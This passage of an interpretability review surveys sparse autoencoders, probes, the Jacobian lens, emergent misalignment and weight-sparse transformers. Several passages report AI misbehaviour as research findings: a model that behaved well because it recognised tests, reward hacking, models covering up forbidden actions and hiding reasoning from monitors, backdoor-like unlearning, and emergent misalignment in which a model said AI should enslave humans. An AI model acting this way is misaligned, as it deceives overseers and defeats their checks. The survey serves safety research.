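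To choose between divisions, Gauderis and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to write each one down. Their example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the model:

- As a single matrix, it has 256 weights and 3 diagram elements, which takes 2,096 bits.
- With separate parts for animal and colour that share an intermediate step, it takes 1,824 bits.
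- With that shared link to the colour part removed, it has 200 weights and 9 elements, which takes 1,744 bits.

The cleanest division also has the shortest description, but this ranking depends on how many bits each diagram element is assumed to take. If each took 80 bits, the single matrix would take 2,288 bits and the cleanest division 2,320, so the undivided model would have the shorter description. Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants matter less than the direction of the comparison, but here changing the constants can reverse that direction. They also acknowledge that a short description isn't always easy for people to understand. They treat it as a conjecture that most of a capable system's important behaviour is understandable to people.

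### Choosing among several answers

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be faithful to the same circuit. The circuit itself is one such description, though not a useful one. Méloux and colleagues were concerned with explanations that conflict at the same level of detail.

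One reply is that even conflicting explanations can be useful. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

This works as long as the explanations agree on what the researcher needs to know. An explanation that correctly predicts the network's output can still be a poor guide to editing the network. In the example with neurons $A$ and $B$, all three circuits correctly predict the normal output, but a researcher who thought $A$ alone was responsible and deleted it to stop the behaviour would find that nothing changed.

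Others would choose by explanatory virtues such as simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for interpretability. Simplicity rules out circuits with useless extra connections, probably including many of the 85. But Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

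A third proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and counting how many, $n$, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 randomised copies does as well, $p$ is about 0.048. The test takes little compute for many methods and would catch the false discoveries in untrained networks. But two incompatible explanations can both beat every randomised copy, so the paper also recommends reporting every explanation that remains, along with experiments that might separate them. Even researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm should do this, because they still need evidence that favours it over the alternatives.

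Hu and colleagues would extend this to the choice of parts. They would have researchers treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies, and revise it after checking what stays the same across prompts, training runs and methods. In the copying task, for example, researchers could report the connections that most of the extracted circuits share and leave out the rest.

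## Which approach explains, predicts and controls more

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can still compare how well each one accounts for everything the network does, predicts its behaviour on new inputs, and helps them change the network. A complete account is the hardest of these to achieve, and researchers have failed to give one even for a network whose weights would fit on a single printed page.

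### A network with 432 weights

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theoretical problems in AI safety. The networks perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but failed.

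That network receives ten numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second largest. It keeps 16 hidden values, $h$, and updates them after each number $x_t$:

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_{t-1}+W^{hi}x_t)$$

After the last number, a third matrix, $W^{oh}$, turns the hidden values into a score for each position. The three matrices have 256, 16 and 160 entries. A programmer could solve the same task with a few lines of code that track the two largest numbers so far and their positions. But that program doesn't explain this network, which may work differently and make mistakes that the program doesn't.

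For Hilton, explaining a model means estimating its loss or accuracy *mechanistically*, by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. The network chooses among ten positions, so an easy but poor estimate is that it is right 10% of the time. The centre judges better estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with the computation it took. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time. Running it on 1,000 random sequences typically estimates its accuracy to within about one percentage point, so a mechanistic estimate should get as close with no more computation. Hilton would consider it a major research breakthrough if anyone managed this for the 432-weight network.

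The other, surprise accounting, measures in bits how unlikely the network's success still looks to someone who has the explanation. If we expected a network to guess and it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the surprise is 1,000 bits. An explanation that derives every answer from the weights but relies on 30 coincidences, each with an even chance of happening, reduces the surprise to 30 bits. Hilton counts a model as fully understood when the remaining surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

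Neel Nanda and colleagues worked to a more familiar standard in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it treats each number as an angle, $2\pi ka/113$, for a few values of $k$, and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. Its score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

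$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, the next number would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably, so the network combines several frequencies (values of $k$). Removing those frequencies damaged its performance, but removing others did not.

This explanation identifies an algorithm, locates it in the network and predicts the effects of ablation. It isn't enough to determine the network's accuracy, which also depends on how well the MLP approximates the products in those identities. Hilton mentions work on modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models in this stricter sense.

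A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Modular addition has a regular mathematical structure that the trained network repeats across many weights, and nobody has found anything as tidy in the 432-weight network. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a whole language model by adding up its parts. It doesn't favour studying wholes instead, because any method that deduced the accuracy from the weights, including a theory of the network as a single dynamical system, would meet Hilton's standard.

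### Sparse autoencoders against probes

People who want to use interpretability on today's models don't need a complete account, but they need their tools to work better than simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders had trouble outperforming simpler tools.

In early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe takes the activation $x$ and calculates $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. The team expected a classifier built from a few interpretable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The linear probes did better, and SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team published these results in March as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and gave the method a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott cited that decision in AI Frontiers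 two months later.

A probe can use the entire activation, while a classifier built on learned features loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Suppose harmful prompts shift an activation by (1, 3), and the nearest learned feature lies along (1, 0). The feature measures a shift of 1, but a probe along (1, 3) measures 3.16, which is much easier to tell from noise.

However, a linear probe, like a reading vector, is a direction in activation space. So the result counts against one method of finding parts, and slightly supports the view that some parts exist.

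In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained their team's wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They say they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but they couldn't say what reducing the error without eliminating it would allow anyone to do. They learned far more from *proxy tasks*, objective tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. They now recommend "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and designing something more complex only if those fail.

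Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well because it recognised them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same time, concludes that simple steering did more here than complex methods.

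If the vector also weakened the model's caution, that would account for part of the rise, so the 8% needs careful interpretation. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length would help to estimate the size of that part.

Probes have also become practical monitors. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect that signal in real time.

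The change of direction had critics. One reader of the DeepMind essay argued that important discoveries seldom start from a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. Another thought that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources and don't use a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not anyone understands more. That seems right about probes, since a probe could detect harmful intent perfectly and reveal nothing about how the model arrives at it or what later layers do with it.

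Nanda and colleagues say that complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule it out. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports the gloomier view that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

### Single neurons as tools

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect misbehaviour without labelled examples. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automatic description and the words its output tends to promote.

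The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The steering result is more surprising, because the vectors came from the model's original training and nobody had fitted them to the task.

A component that detects something well may still be poor at causing it, because the effect of what it adds to the stream depends on which later components respond. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, that a feature's links to later components indicate whether steering with it will work. So someone who wants to use a component to control the model needs to know something about the later components it connects to, even if they can describe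 the component alone.

*Neuron Persona Library* pushes each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in the language model Qwen3-8B, one at a time and in both directions, and records the model's reply to "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus."

The pushes were very large, though. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and the researchers reduced them only if the reply was incoherent. A vector of that size, at right angles to the existing stream, would account for about 61% of the new stream's squared length. The results are therefore better evidence of how later layers respond to an overwhelming signal than of what each neuron normally does. The experiment also used a single prompt, and an AI model labelled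 the replies. Still, when the researchers reran 580 clear cases with the computation batched in three different ways, 536 came out the same.

Examining neurons added most to what behaviour alone reveals when researchers audited models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in and hidden. They also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, though someone who saw only the model's wrong answers could easily have concluded that it was gone. The unlearning methods that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a response that only certain inputs trigger.

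### Narrow training, broad changes

One of the hidden behaviours in those tests was emergent misalignment, which researchers on both sides can use as evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues, who described it in 2025, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered too.

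An attempt to change one behavior changed the model's behavior in general. Later studies traced much of that change to a few components, so it may be weaker evidence for integration than it looks.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training only nine rank-one additions to its weights, which have the same form as the subcomponents in parameter decomposition. Six of the nine contributed to misalignment in general, and two only to misalignment on the topic of the training data. They also found a direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers in one model. Removing it from other misaligned models, including some trained on different data, greatly reduced their misaligned answers too.

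Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders for the same purpose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The feature that most influenced the misalignment represented what they called a toxic persona. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Autoencoders did well here because nobody knew in advance what to look for, so there were no labels to train a probe on.

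In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) studied the related problem of models fine-tuned to be harmful. Suppressing a small group of autoencoder features while the model ran lowered the rate of harmful output from 70% to 10% without making the model worse at predicting text. But the remaining 10% means that those features didn't account for all of the harmful behavior, and the measure of text prediction, an average over ordinary text, could miss damage to a rare ability.

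A small calculation shows how the broad change and the simple remedy can go together. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave on topic $i$ is

$$y_i=m+s_i$$

where $m$ is shared by all topics and $s_i$ belongs to one. Everything starts at 0, and training pushes $y_{\text{code}}$ up to 2. Gradient descent changes $m$ and $s_{\text{code}}$ equally, because each has the same effect on the error, so both end at 1. Every other topic now has a tendency of 1 as well, although no training example concerned it. Setting $m$ back to 0 repairs all the other topics at once and leaves $y_{\text{code}}$ at 1.

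In this model, $m$ is a separable component that researchers can describe and remove. Ordinary training does not isolate the tendency to misbehave on code, because the easiest way to change that tendency is to change something that other topics share. The nine additions fit this model somewhat, since six resemble $m$ and two resemble $s_i$. The same group later trained a model to give bad advice about medicine alone, but only by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects.

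Whether people can change one part of a network alone therefore depends on whether "part" means a component or a behaviour. They can remove the misalignment direction fairly cleanly, but they can't assume that training on a narrow set of examples will produce a narrow change. Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had is consistent with this. If training mostly strengthens or weakens existing components, its side effects will depend on what else those components do.

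### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on features and circuits, changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

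People have more need to examine activations now, partly because they can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

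Another reason is that researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this translation and uses them on deployed models, although Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The Jacobian lens

One of these tools is the Jacobian lens, with which Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' outputs into words. It can also list the words that a whole internal state tends to make a model say, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be its final value at the same or a later token. The lens starts from the average

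$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over positions in 1,000 prompts. To interpret a particular state $h$, researchers calculate

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr)$$

and look at the highest-scoring words. In effect, one fixed matrix stands in for all the remaining layers.

The lens averages effects across prompts to separate what a state represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose a direction always raises the score of "spider" by 1, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 only in the 1% of prompts that ask about legs. Its average effects are 1 and 0.03, so the lens lists "spider". Ranking the effects in a single prompt about legs would put "eight" first.

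*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarised for general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses this lens to build a theory of the whole model. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, and that information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and speech when it enters a small shared store. The Anthropic researchers looked for something with a similar role in language models.

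Their candidate, the J-space, consists of the states that are sums of a few of the lens's word directions, each with a positive weight. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with complex internal reasoning. The J-space is active only in a middle range of layers and holds little at once. Its directions connect to unusually many earlier and later components.

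When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

This research divides the network more coarsely than circuit research does. The model stays fluent when the J-space is suppressed, which is evidence that two very large parts of the network can be changed separately. But the smaller part seems to be connected to nearly everything, much as consumption is in Simon's economy. The problem of uniqueness also returns. The lens has more word directions than the stream has dimensions, so an activation has many possible descriptions, and the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily how many words each description may use.

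Anthropic's global workspace paper lists other limits of its lens. The lens only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens, its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and the researchers think it captures the workspace only approximately. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* usefully distinguishes the lens as a technique from the J-space as a claim about models, since the lens could be a good tool even if the comparison with a workspace is wrong. Anthropic also published several invited commentaries, including one by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and another by Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model.

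### Translating activations into prose

A list of words leaves a good deal unsaid. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

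$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. It has the form of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of feature strengths.

The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The text therefore leaves out a lot, since the typical error is still 45% to 63% as large as an activation's typical distance from the average.

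In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A text description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the steering worked only about half the time. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model answered English prompts in other languages. They suggested that it represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

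The main weakness is confabulation. Given a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. This is hard to avoid because the training objective barely penalizes naming the wrong king when two kings of the same dynasty lead to nearly the same reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more likely to be true.

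*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such tools fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a sentence, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. The first point is fair, since the method relies on two more networks that are themselves unexplained. The second goes too far. AI agents searching for the cause of bad behaviour in a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than without them. The descriptions are often wrong about details, but they can still be a good source of hypotheses if someone checks them another way.

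### Wholes, or incomplete answers

Google DeepMind's team said it had stopped pursuing complete explanations because progress was slow and simple methods had succeeded. Anthropic's team cited urgent problems and the difficulty of the task. Neither gave the indivisibility of networks as a reason. Most of the tools that did well also count as parts in the sense used in this debate. A probe, a steering vector, a neuron's output and a word direction in the Jacobian lens are all directions that people can use without knowing how to divide the rest of the network. The text descriptions cover an entire activation, but the rabbit experiment worked by turning an edit into a direction.

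So the results mostly support the usefulness of features and circuits rather than their completeness. To support the view of networks as wholes, a description of the whole network would have to predict behaviour better than an account of its parts and their interactions, when both use the same labels and the same amount of computation. The comparison between probes and sparse autoencoders didn't meet that condition, because the probe used labelled examples to find its direction, while the sparse autoencoder learned its features without labels.

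The workspace study comes closer, because its theory led to a prediction that nobody would have drawn from a list of features. If a model's silent reasoning passes through representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, and removing the new representations from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

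But emergent misalignment suggests another explanation. Training on statements of principle may strengthen a component that many kinds of good conduct share, just as training on insecure code strengthened one shared by many kinds of bad conduct. Researchers could test this by training a second model to state the same principles in unrelated situations. If the workspace account is right, that model should improve much less.

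## Whether training can make networks more separable

All these tools work on networks that are already trained. Training usually rewards only the right output and does not specify how the network is organised inside. Some researchers have therefore asked whether different training would produce networks with more separable parts. If it would, the difficulty of separating today's models into parts may come more from how people train them than from neural networks in general.

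### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel gives the whole picture. The researchers could also display any neuron's activations as a picture, which showed the neuron's output for every pixel.

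One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures without a target set by the site. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them to make the next generation, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

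In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture kept its shape. In the trained network, the same kind of change smeared the skull in ways that didn't correspond to anything recognisable. The researchers picked these examples, but they published all the others.

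They say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect each other. They contrast this with an ideal, the *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps the mechanisms for unrelated regularities separate.

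Fracture and entanglement have quite different consequences for separability. Suppose brightness depends only on horizontal position, $x$. One network calculates $2|x|$, and another calculates

$$2\max(x,0)+2\max(-x,0)$$

Both networks give 6 at $x=3$ and at $x=-3$. Changing the 2 to 1 in the unified network gives 3 at both points. Changing the first 2 to 1 in the fractured network gives 3 at $x=3$ but leaves 6 at $x=-3$, breaking the symmetry. Yet the fractured network's two halves are perfectly separable. Because they aren't entangled, anyone can describe, credit or change either one alone.

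Kumar and colleagues cite the way Claude adds 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture, because the model uses a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm. The same experiment is also some of the better evidence for separable parts, because suppressing the model's last-digit features left its estimate of the sum's size roughly correct.

### What the skull can and cannot show

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was tidy along different axes, as a rotated network would be. They looked for other axes and also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on treating any neuron as a unit. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways.

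The experiment shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in how separable their parts are. It is less useful for comparing learning methods. Picbreeder made each generation by altering networks, and visitors kept the offspring they liked, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced coherent new pictures. The weight test measures almost exactly that property, and the other network's training did not reward it.

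The trained network also had only one skull to learn from. No example showed a mouth opening while the eyes stayed still, so nothing in the training data favored representing the two separately. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or trillions, and leave the question for later experiments.

Their explanation is mainly about the order in which structure develops. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything like a face, and later changes built on it. They also cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed at fixed Picbreeder images, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. That suggests the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. A language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and might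 develop separate arithmetic for calculus because it hasn't yet learned general arithmetic. Choosing a better order by hand for everything on the internet is impractical, though *Easing Optimization Paths* (2025) describes a hand-designed curriculum for a small controlled task.

The evidence about large models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for the two problems. But it might have used one mechanism both times and given it a wrong number in the second case. GPT-4 made no such mistake, which they say could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that it had more patches for particular cases. If a success like this doesn't count against the hypothesis, behaviour alone can't test it, and researchers have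 to examine the network's internals.

### A loss that rewards regular patterns

In November 2026, two of the same researchers and their colleagues reported a way to push gradient descent towards tidier networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder that compresses the main network's activation patterns and tries to rebuild them. The main network then minimises

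$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat r_k-r_k\|^2$$

where $r_k$ is one of $K$ activation patterns, $\hat r_k$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $n$ is the number of examples in the batch. In one version, $r_k$ is a single neuron's activations over all the examples. In another, it is a whole layer's activations on one example, and the formula divides by a slightly different number. Each pattern is rescaled first, so the main network can't cheat by shrinking its activations.

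An autoencoder trained on every example would gradually adapt to the messiest patterns, and the main network would no longer be under pressure to change them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update the autoencoder only on the examples it already reconstructs best, so the main network has to make the others easier to reconstruct.

They tried this on a Picbreeder butterfly. In the single-neuron version, the autoencoder has to summarise each neuron's activations at 65,536 pixels in two numbers, along with a label for the neuron's layer and type. The resulting networks had more symmetric neurons than an ordinarily trained one, though the results varied with the random starting point and both versions drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. The single-neuron version also produced many redundant neurons, which isn't surprising because making neurons alike is an easy way to make them compressible.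 This redundancy falls short of having one mechanism for each regularity.

The numerical evidence comes from training a small transformer on division modulo 97. The model first memorises its training examples and much later learns to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps, over eight runs, before the model solved 99% of new problems. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, already reduces this number.

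| What the extra loss acts on | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention connection across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One MLP neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 succeeded) | only 1 of 8 succeeded |
| A layer's MLP neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

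These effects are large, but any kind of compression produces some of the gain. An autoencoder with fixed random weights, applied to each layer's attention, cut the number of steps from 98,000 to 33,000. Each step also takes more computation than usual. The single-neuron version needs a slot for every possible input, so it can't be used on ordinary text, and all the versions so far assume sequences of fixed length.

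Faster grokking is evidence that regular patterns help a network generalise, but not yet that the network has separable parts, because a pattern can be easy to compress and still mix several functions. The weight-by-weight test on the skull network would be more informative about separability than the appearance of the butterfly network's neurons.

Sheppard and colleagues draw a lesson for interpretability that I think deserves more attention than the speedups.

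A network may sometimes be hard to interpret because it has learned a jumble of heuristics, which even a better dictionary would not separate into clear parts. Researchers tend to assume instead that their tools are at fault. Sheppard and colleagues add that a network can be hard to interpret and still have learned something good.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell from 100% at the start of training to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This makes it harder for a network to spread a concept over many neurons, because each neuron has only a few connections.

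They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

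The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. These components have 41 connections in all to the rest of the network, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task.

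Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict when the model would make mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the model should treat the nested list as flat. It did make this mistake on long lists. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list could also cause the opposite mistake.

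That is a better test than ablation, because the explanation predicted errors on new inputs. But the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out other components that have 1,217 more. Fixing everything else at its average is also a lenient test, as the six subcomponents that predicted "her" showed.

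*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

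The disadvantage of more separable networks comes partly from hardware and training methods, which could improve, but part of it may be more basic. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that a dense MLP of width $d$ can compute with up to about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 1,000, that is about a million features, while a network that gave each feature its own neuron would have room for only 1,000. Some gains in legibility may not bring this disadvantage, though. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements made nearly all the final-layer neurons of a vision model easy to interpret.

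### Where circuits come from

A theory of how networks form circuits would make that process easier to change. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that gradient descent tends to form general circuits. The earlier model of misbehaviour, $y_i=m+s_i$, in which training on one topic raised the shared term $m$ and the topic's own term $s_i$ equally, gives one possible reason. If training raises ten topics to 2 together, all ten raise $m$ but only one raises each $s_i$, so $m$ ends at about 1.82 and each $s_i$ at 0.18. More varied data therefore favours the shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues hoped a trillion skulls might have this effect. But the calculation assumes that a shared term already exists.

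The essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) began as a defence of a Darwinian view in which circuits are the units that gradient descent selects. It offers two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". Judging by the names, "prune" means that training thins out circuits present from the start, and "precipitate" means that circuits gradually condense out of a network that had none.

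While writing the essay, the author came to think that this view takes the hardest part for granted, which is defining a circuit and its environment. The view's predictions depend on how both are defined, and the obvious choices don't seem consistent with each other. The essay treats the missing definition as the main problem.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose two circuits add their outputs, and training raises the total to 1. Each circuit's output is the product of its weights, which all start at 0.1 in the weaker circuit and 0.2 in the stronger.

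| Weights in each circuit | Outputs at the start | Outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 and 0.008 | about 0.005 and 0.995 |

If two duplicate circuits have two weights each, both grow by the same factor and survive, so the network keeps a redundant copy. If they have three weights each, the stronger circuit grows faster and takes over almost completely. Whether selection removes duplicates therefore depends on how many weights belong to a circuit, and someone who draws the circuit's boundary differently will expect a different result.

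The essay tentatively suggests working backwards from the idea that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together", and looking for things that training selects together. This would give researchers a reason to prefer one way of dividing the network over others without having to ablate the finished network. The author calls the proposal incomplete.

### Whether sparse networks reveal anything about ordinary ones

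A sceptic could accept every result on sparse transformers and still argue that finding few connections in a network forced to have few tells us nothing about networks trained without that constraint. The skull example strengthens this objection because it shows that two networks can behave identically while having very different internal structures.

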